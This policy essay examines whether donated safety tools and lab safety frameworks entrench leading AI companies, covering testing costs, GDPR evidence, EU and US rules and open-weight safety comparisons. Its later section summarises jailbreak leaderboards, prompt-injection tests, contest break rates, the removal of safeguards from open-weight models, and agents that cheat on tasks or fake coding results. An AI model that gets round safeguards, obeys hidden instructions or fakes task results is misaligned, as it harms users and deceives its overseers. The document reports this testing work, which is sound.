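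Now suppose the donor normally uses 100 million tokens a run, and the regulator bases its rule on the donated method and requires the same number. The tests would then cost $2.5 million, even though the software is still free.

| | No donation, 10 million tokens a run | Donated tool, 10 million tokens a run | Donated tool, 100 million tokens a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or adapting | $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
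| Running the tests | $250,000 | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Total | $650,000 | $290,000 | $2,540,000 |
| Share of revenue, $10 million firm | 6.5% | 2.9% | 25.4% |
| Share of revenue, $10 billion firm | 0.0065% | 0.0029% | 0.0254% |

A quarter of a year's revenue would probably stop the small firm from releasing the model. The large firm would hardly notice, even if it released ten models a year. The small firm is worse off than with no donation once the rule requires more than

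($650,000 − $40,000) / (5,000 × $5) = 24.4 million tokens a run.

So the requirement only has to grow about two and a half times to wipe out the benefit of the free software.

This all depends on whether the donation raised the requirement. If the regulator would have required 100 million tokens anyway, the donated tool still saves the firm $360,000. If nobody knows which will happen, the firm can weigh a certain saving of $360,000 against a possible extra cost of $2.25 million. On average, it comes out ahead if the chance that the donation pushes the rule up to 100 million tokens is below 16%. Critics therefore need to show only a fairly small chance of this happening, but they have not yet shown that any regulator has raised a requirement because of a donated tool.

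Requiring longer tests might also be justified, since short ones can miss dangerous abilities. Only the part of the extra $2.25 million that a neutral body wouldn't have required counts as entrenchment.

The table assumes both firms pay the same price per token, which understates the disadvantage to the donor's rivals. If the accepted test uses the donor's model as auditor and judge, the donor pays only what it costs to run that model, while everyone else pays the list price. If running it costs $1 per million tokens, the donor spends $500,000 on tests for which a start-up pays $2.5 million, and some of the start-up's money goes to the donor. Petri's software already lets developers choose the auditor and judge, and a rule that accepted any competent choice would remove most of this advantage.

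The table also leaves out wages. Paying someone $80 an hour to read one transcript in ten, at an hour each, would add $40,000, as much as adapting the tool costs. Transcripts of runs ten times as long would probably take longer to read.

### Cheaper AI and lighter duties

The price of running a model of any given ability has been falling quickly, which helps the small firm in this example. With the other figures unchanged, the donation leaves the firm better off as long as the rule requires fewer than

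10 + 72/p million tokens a run,

where p is the price in dollars per million tokens. At $5 that gives 24.4 million, as before. At $1 it gives 82 million, and at 80 cents it gives 100 million. If prices halved every year, the firm would reach that point in under three years, and even the most demanding version of the rule would then cost it no more than building its own tool for the lighter one.

A smaller developer may not get the full benefit of falling token prices, because prices fall most for abilities that used to be at the frontier. If the accepted test always uses the newest model as its judge, the developer will keep paying the newest model's price. Regulators may also ask for longer tests as tokens get cheaper, which could leave the developer's bill unchanged.

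Cheaper AI also reduces the value of the donation. Coding agents can now do much of the work of writing test software. If they cut the building cost from $400,000 to $100,000, the free tool saves only $60,000. At $5 per million tokens, the firm is then worse off once the rule requires more than 12.4 million tokens a run. Because programming will be cheap in a few years, the strongest reason to use a donated test may then be that customers recognise its results.

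Lighter legal duties for small firms would change the result faster than prices would. If the law exempts the $10 million firm, as some AI laws do with smaller developers, it can adapt the free tool for $40,000 and run as many tests as it can afford. A partial exemption that required 500 runs instead of 5,000 could also work, since even the 100-million-token version would then cost $290,000 in total. But a firm that grew just past the threshold would have to spend the full $2.54 million. And even if the law exempts the start-up, a bank that has seen a full set of results from Anthropic may ask the start-up for one too.

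### What Europe's data protection law did to smaller firms

No AI testing rule has been in force long enough to show who gains from it. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. GDPR limits how firms collect and use personal data rather than requiring safety tests, but it shows what can happen when large and small firms have the same duties.

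*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018, the researchers visited more than 27,000 websites using software that made each visit appear to come from France, and recorded which suppliers each site connected to. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average site used 15% fewer suppliers, and those dropped were mostly small. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google.

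Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent, so a monopoly gives 10,000. The index for all suppliers rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%. The 25-point rise is small in absolute terms, since American regulators use 100 points as a threshold when they examine mergers. But the index rose by 239 points for visitor statistics and by 161 for social media services.

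The law did not require websites to keep using Google. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred big suppliers because those suppliers had better products or seemed less of a legal risk. If cautious buyers of AI behave the same way, a start-up could pass the same free tests as a famous lab and still lose the sale.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures because this industry changes quickly and they had no clean comparison group. The reversal may also reflect weak enforcement more than competition, since regulators did not issue fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

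Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior*, estimated how the law changed traffic to 6,387 popular websites in 13 countries, using visits by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU as a comparison. After 18 months, the average site had lost 10% of its weekly visits, though about a quarter of sites gained visits. The smallest tenth of sites had lost 21.5% and the largest tenth 9%, but the losses didn't shrink steadily with size in between. Miller and colleagues think the losses came partly from restrictions on using data to attract visitors, which hurt small sites for reasons unrelated to paperwork. An AI testing rule wouldn't have that effect, so the gap between small and large sites is a poor guide to how such a rule would affect small developers.

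Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a cloud-computing company to compare firms in the EU with similar ones in the US. They estimate that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, made data 22% more expensive to use, with smaller increases for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. These figures exclude multinationals. They also exclude one-off expenses, such as redesigning a system, which a small firm would find hardest to spread over its sales.

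Studies of profits have similar findings. Frey and Presidente (2024) found that technology firms exposed to the European market lost 2.1% of their profits, through higher costs rather than lower sales. In their earlier estimates, published by VoxEU, the largest technology companies showed no significant loss, while small IT firms lost twice the average for all firms. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, also found that small and medium-sized European firms that rely heavily on data fared worst in the first year. Together, these studies make it quite likely that a uniform duty costs small firms proportionally more. They don't show that the damage is usually severe, and none of them tests whether free compliance tools would have reduced it.

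In Johnson and colleagues' data, websites' use of privacy compliance suppliers more than doubled by the end of 2018, and the concentration index for that market rose from 3,825 to 5,985. Yet TrustArc, which had led the market, won none of its head-to-head contests with competitors, though there were very few because less than 2% of sites used such a supplier when the law took effect. Still, the legal duty seems to have pushed websites towards a few compliance tools within seven months, without protecting the earlier leader.

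## How company safety frameworks enter law

The leading labs' written safety frameworks have come closer to becoming law than anything else they have given away. California requires the largest developers to publish one, the EU's code of practice commits its signatories to one, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If regulators have accepted a donor's methods as proof of safety anywhere, as the Recognition premise requires, they should have done so in these rules.

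### What a framework commits a company to

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before its developer treats it as dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares different companies' thresholds, and the ones for biological weapons are a good example.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set its threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns groups with low to medium resources and depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale".

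A single experimental result could cross one of these thresholds and not another, even though they sound nearly the same. Suppose science graduates using a model complete twice as many steps of a known recipe as graduates with only a search engine. OpenAI would probably call that High. Google DeepMind would still have to estimate how often the extra steps would lead to an attack and how many people it would hurt, and two honest teams could easily disagree about those estimates.

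The developer tests the model against its thresholds, usually before release and sometimes during training. If the model crosses one, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and others, such as classifiers, stop users from getting dangerous help. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold. Frameworks also set conditions for stopping development. Meta, for example, commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk.

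METR found nine common elements in the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Companies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing of evaluations | 9 |
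| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards and oversight, but fewer make promises that could stop them from releasing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements, as do Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. NVIDIA has five and Cohere, a Canadian developer, has four. A law requiring all nine would therefore create new work for Cohere, and also for NVIDIA, a large company, but almost none for the incumbents. METR cautions that the policies differ a good deal even where they share an element, and that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

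### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The format therefore came from outside the incumbent labs, although they were the first to use it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The commitments asked each company to set its own thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". By METR's count, eight of the twenty had not published a framework by the end of 2025.

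The EU went further with its AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. Its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

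California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, came into force in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and lists the subjects it must cover. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that largely remodelled it on SB 53.

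| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who needs a framework | How it refers to industry practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Tests must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Framework must cover "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" |
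| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | Yearly review had to consider "industry best practices" in the version of June 2025; the amended law borrows California's list of subjects |

The two American laws do not apply to most small developers. A start-up with $10 million in revenue, like the one that spent a quarter of its income on testing, would not have to write a framework in either state. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, California would still require it to publish a report on the model and give prompt notice of serious incidents. New York also exempts accredited universities that do research.

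The EU has no revenue threshold, and its computing threshold is ten times lower than California's. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has no duties under California's law but has the full set in Europe. The code offers small firms some simplified ways to comply. It also allows lighter testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. This option is easier for established developers to use, because the code treats a company as knowing enough about its own earlier models to make the comparison. A newcomer has no earlier models, so it would have to find an outside model it can examine just as closely, which in practice probably means an open-weight one.

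Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, partly because the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading labs already did. The former congressional staffer made a similar point to Wei and colleagues in 2024, saying that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practice. The staffer also predicted that this would force smaller competitors up to the same level, which doesn't fit SB 53 because the law leaves out companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

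### Who wrote the European code

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, drafted the EU code. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The Commission's AI Office ran the process, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts.

Participants could not all comment on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the companies that build the models had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they typed in questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The Commission had announced the workshops openly and explained that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. That partly justifies the arrangement, because those who have to carry out a rule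 know best whether it can work, but they also have the most to gain from weakening it.

The companies' complaints suggest that they did not write the code to their own taste. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. However, complaining about a rule is also a fairly standard way to bargain over the next one.

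The code's contents are better evidence than who took part in drafting it. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. METR's comparison shows that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus on much the same risks. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks also cover unlawful discrimination, which isn't one of the four, although signatories must consider other risks case by case. On its face, this looks like Embedding, with the incumbents' view of which harms matter most now built into European rules.

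Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the code. On that point, the regulators may have influenced the company rather than the reverse. Many of the researchers who worry about these risks also move between labs, universities and government, so the same list of risks could have appeared in company frameworks and the code without anyone lobbying for it.

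The evidence on who holds seats is clearer for technical standards. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the joint committee that writes Europe's AI standards and found that 55% (about 79) came from companies or consultancies and 9% (about 13) from civil society. The European standards bodies can reply that national delegations vote on the final texts, and that EU rules support organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses. Still, the six-to-one ratio matters because the committee's hard work is drafting, and a person who turns up every week with a text tends to get most of it adopted.

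This committee mainly writes standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, not for frontier models. Its membership shows who would probably have the time to write a European standard for frontier models, which doesn't exist yet. The count also puts a consultant who advises small firms in the same category as a Microsoft employee, so it is a rather crude measure of what the incumbents control.

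### A federal review that few people have read

In the US, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order doesn't compel anyone to share information. Federal agencies had 60 days to work out how the reviews would run.

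The White House announced that it had met its August 1 deadline for an AI framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

On August 4 the White House reviewed its AI vetting framework with staff from top technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would focus on the best American models and would not apply to open-weight ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations.

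In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), they write that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews and warn that unaccountable governance of AI would probably lose the public's trust. They also say that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls the framework the only federal check on models before deployment.

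The nonprofit Protect Democracy had by then sued over an unanswered request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House about the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On October 13, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still could not say which models the framework covered or who had access to it. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

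Anyone can inspect a donated tool, whatever its flaws. A start-up that suspects Petri of favouring Claude can download the seeds, run them on its own model and publish its objections. It can do none of this with a framework it has never seen. When Conner wrote, the companies at the August meeting had had ten weeks to prepare for the government's reviews, and everyone else had had none. This gave incumbents an advantage that came from neither safer products nor donated tools.

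Parts of a safety test can reasonably be kept secret. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them, which is why MLCommons keeps its official prompts confidential. A test for hacking ability may also reveal weaknesses in real systems. But MLCommons publishes its hazard categories and its grading scale. The White House could likewise publish which models it reviews, what risks it looks for and what happens to a model that does badly, while keeping the test questions secret.

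The reported exemption for open-weight models makes the effect on rivals harder to judge. If it is real, most of the developers whom the White House left out of the preview wouldn't have to go through the review, so the secrecy harms them less than it first appears. But the only sources for the exemption are three anonymous people, and it wouldn't cover a start-up with a closed model.

Labs may also feel pressure to accept a "voluntary" review. Earlier in the summer the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

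### Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described that episode as "a bit of a wake-up call". In July 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage firms' self-regulator, which is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The leading labs would pay for the body. At first they would voluntarily submit their models about 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

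Hassabis included some protection against capture by the companies that pay. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, which would include Turing Award winners and other experts as well as representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that the SEC is the only federal agency that already has the legal authority to oversee bodies of this kind. The rules would cover every frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country.

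The idea was popular with people who might be subject to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. This support would not have reassured Stigler, who thought that industries usually acquire the regulation that suits them.

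Most of the critics whom Kahn quotes expect the body to be too soft, and they have FINRA's record to point to. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a fine of several million dollars now and then than to comply properly. In the first year that FINRA could label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. (SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers.)

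*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) would limit self-regulatory bodies to a narrow role under public oversight. Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted a clear path to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

Bennett's complaint is also relevant to rivals. A fine that a large brokerage treats as a running cost could put a small one out of business, so a lenient regulator can still be hard on newcomers. The critics of Hassabis's plan say little about this, and his safeguards only partly deal with it. A majority-independent board can stop Google from dictating the rules, but the body would still need working tests within months, because Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year. The quickest way would be to adopt existing tests. Petri would be an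 obvious candidate because it has a steward, documentation and a government user.

While testing is voluntary, a lab that dislikes its results can leave and withdraw its funding, which gives the testing body's staff a reason to be lenient. A law requiring every lab to take part and pay would remove that threat, so the body could be tougher on its biggest funders, but it would also prevent their rivals from opting out. If the tests happened to suit the incumbents' models, a start-up with an equally safe model would still have to pass them or stay out of the American market. Of all the arrangements described here, this one could most easily make the full entrenchment argument true.

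Even the voluntary stage might matter commercially. Hassabis told Axios that companies would value the "frontier" label because it shows that a model is important enough to test, and called it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". A bank choosing a supplier might well value the label too, in which case a company too small to qualify for testing would lose business to companies that had been tested.

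For a few weeks the plan looked likely to go ahead. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* treated the regulator as close enough to argue over its details. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began work on a body of their own.

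The administration had in any case wanted industry to take the lead. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) quotes the White House's advice to Congress in March, which was to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates such standards and was understandably pleased.)

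On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new name for AI. They agreed to four layers of control: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord carries no penalties, and *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that companies don't have to publish their audit results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

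The accord commits its signatories to less than several of them had already promised. None of its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a capability threshold or a condition for stopping, while the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta policies that METR compared all included both. The accord would therefore do little to hold back rivals, because a start-up could meet most of its terms with a competent engineer, an outside auditor and a couple of independent directors.

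In a less noticed clause that may matter more, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord suggests these might one day become law.

### Whether the law recognises tools or only practices

None of the published rules names Petri, Llama Guard or any other donated tool. The EU's AI Act comes closest by referring to "standardised protocols and tools", but it doesn't list any. The rules recognise the practices that donated tools and frameworks embody, such as setting thresholds, testing against them and bringing in outsiders to check. A company can do all of that with its own software, so the Recognition premise, read strictly, is false of these laws as they stand. Only a small group of people can tell whether it holds for the federal framework, which is another reason to publish that framework.

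A looser version of the premise, that leading companies could define terms the law leaves open, is harder to dismiss. Someone has to decide what "state of the art" and "industry-consensus best practices" mean, and California's law doesn't specify whose consensus counts. Six of the most powerful companies in AI have agreed to meet and write best practices, and their list would be the natural one to cite. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up could produce another list.

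Suppose the six agree next spring that a proper check for deception means at least 150 automated conversations, scored by a judge model from another company. That standard describes Petri fairly well without naming it. A seventh developer, large enough for SB 53 to apply, tests for deception by examining its model's internal workings. When it next updates its framework, it has to describe how it approaches industry-consensus best practices, and the other six have now formed a consensus without it. Their standard therefore has some legal weight, although no legislator has voted on it.

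SB 53 requires the seventh developer to describe its approach, but not to copy anyone else's. The company can write that it considered the conversations and prefers its own method, and then it only has to follow what it wrote. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation such as breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it, but not for choosing a less popular test. The seventh developer's extra work is therefore a few pages of explanation. That asymmetry is very small, and it falls on a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

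The pressure could be greater in Europe, because the Commission can decide that a company's evaluations fall short of the state of the art. An official who reviews many frameworks may find it easier to approve a test that most of them use. After enough reviews, researchers could check for this by comparing how many follow-up questions the Commission sends to companies that use well-known tools and to companies that use their own. The Commission has only had its enforcement powers since August, so there is very little to compare yet.

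Company frameworks can also enter law through courts that look to industry custom, and the frameworks that companies must publish by law are a convenient record of that custom. A court could then judge a start-up's practices against those frameworks even if the start-up was exempt from writing one.

### Whether companies can loosen their own thresholds

Companies can weaken the thresholds they wrote, and some have weakened other parts of their frameworks. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, which is sensible when the science changes every few months, but companies can use the same process to weaken a policy or strengthen it.

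OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks. It also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, shortly before it first applied the standard to a new model. In February 2026, in a third version of its policy, Anthropic gave up its best-known promise, not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on, which may be true but was just as true in 2023, when it made the promise.

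California's law does little to prevent this. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law then holds it to the new version. Publication still provides some check, because journalists and rivals can compare the two versions. The EU is stricter, at least on paper, since the AI Office can judge whether a framework is adequate. The rule about unreached tiers also requires a company whose model passes its highest threshold to define a higher one.

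This is worrying for the public, but it is evidence against the entrenchment argument. An incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals would want fixed, common thresholds that are expensive to meet. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own thresholds and change them later, so a rival gains as much from the flexibility as Anthropic does. Hassabis's plan would remove that flexibility by applying one set of tests to every frontier model. Labs could no longer quietly lower their own standards or choose different ones.

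When a lab loosens its safety framework, the companies that copied the earlier version may lose the most. A start-up that copied Anthropic's text into its customer contracts in 2024 would still be bound by the promise to pause, although Anthropic has since dropped that commitment.

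## Whether common safety tests disadvantage open-weight models

In all twelve frameworks that METR compared, companies promise safeguards on deployed models. A company that runs its model on its own computers has more ways to keep that promise than the maker of an open-weight model, because people who download a model can remove most of its protections. If regulators and buyers rely on tests that give higher scores for protections only a host can provide, an open-weight developer could lose business however carefully it trained its model.

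### Protection around a model and protection inside it

Customers can reach a hosted model only through its developer's website or programming interface. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, a classifier can stop the request before the model receives it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, as its developer trained it to, and a second classifier can check any answer. If the person keeps trying, staff can close the account. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering of safeguards "defence-in-depth".

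When someone downloads an open-weight model, the only safeguard that comes with it is its training to refuse harmful requests. A business can add a free classifier such as Qwen Guard, but someone planning an attack won't add one. People can also alter the model to stop it refusing. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot benchmark in which open-weight models altered this way had almost no guardrails. The protection most likely to survive is for the model never to have learned the dangerous material.

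### FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's tracker

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a security leaderboard in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques for getting past safeguards into 1,500 attacks. They used these to ask models for help with causing harm in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

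Testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks chosen by an expert produced 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 for Grok 4.5. According to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker using FAR.AI's software would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and probably over $14,000 to find one for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

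The leaderboard included only closed models, so it can't show that open-weight models do worse. The equivalent price for an open-weight model would probably be close to zero once someone posted an altered copy online.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard independent, though neither document names a funder and FAR.AI also helps frontier developers test their models. An OpenAI model scored the answers, and OpenAI's models did well. But FAR.AI's staff checked the scoring against 600 answers they had labelled by hand, and bias towards OpenAI's models could hardly explain a gap between zero and several hundred.

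The second comparison does include open-weight models. Whitehead (2026) reported on December 2, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that leading models differed widely in how they behaved as autonomous agents and that open-weight ones fared worst. Whitehead's description fits Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some of its tests measure how easily people can get help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task or obeys malicious instructions hidden in something it reads.

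Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models. In November's contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which belongs to NVIDIA's family of open-weight models. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 3% chance of breaking Terra and a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron.

Gray Swan is a security company (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), so it gains when customers worry about weak models. It has also worked for the labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists it among the outside testers of companies' models before release. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The tracker's front page names no funder, but a note from December 2 credits Meta on the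 cheating test. None of this shows that the results are biased, but "independent" here means only that no lab runs the tracker.

### Whether the tests reward hosting or detect danger

A third comparison provides the clearest evidence for the open-weight developers' complaint. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tested closed models through their makers' services, which may include filters, and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis explains that this simulates how a motivated wrongdoer could use each model. The setup is appropriate for measuring how much help a wrongdoer can get, but it is less informative for a hospital choosing a chatbot, which would probably run an open-weight model behind a classifier.

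Hosting can greatly change a model's score. *RefusalBench* sent 19 models the same prompts about biological research in May 2026 and got refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service, although the more cautious estimate ranges from about 6 to 78 times. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, so *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the service rather than the model's weights. Some of the prompts had legitimate uses, so a host can look safer on a simple count of refusals while being less useful to scientists.

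Filters can also distort tests of ability. On a small personal hacking benchmark by raesene (2026), GPT-5.5 came last with a score of zero because a content filter blocked every attempt. Gemma 4, an open-weight model running on a local machine, scored 6, but this does not show that it is better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

But a developer's own effort seems to matter at least as much as whether it hosts the model or releases the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives results for four closed and four open-weight models on a Stanford safety test with a maximum score of 1. The closed models averaged 0.74 and the open ones 0.63. Scores varied much more within each group, from 0.40 to 0.93 for closed models and from 0.48 to 0.79 for open ones. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored higher than both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In EuroSafeAI's *Research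 Output*, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 is level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gray Swan's cheating test supports the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although both are closed. A filter that looks for questions about weapons wouldn't stop an agent from faking the result of a coding task. If open-weight models also cheat more, a lack of filters can't explain much of the difference.

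The way FAR.AI built its test gives some support to the view that the danger from open-weight models is real. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write the dangerous requests, and they used open-weight models to rate them because closed ones often refused. This is a legitimate use of open models, but the models would also have complied for someone with worse intentions. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

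The tests measure a real difference in what a wrongdoer can do, and the leading labs didn't write them. Artificial Analysis' partners include NVIDIA, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several developers of open models, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

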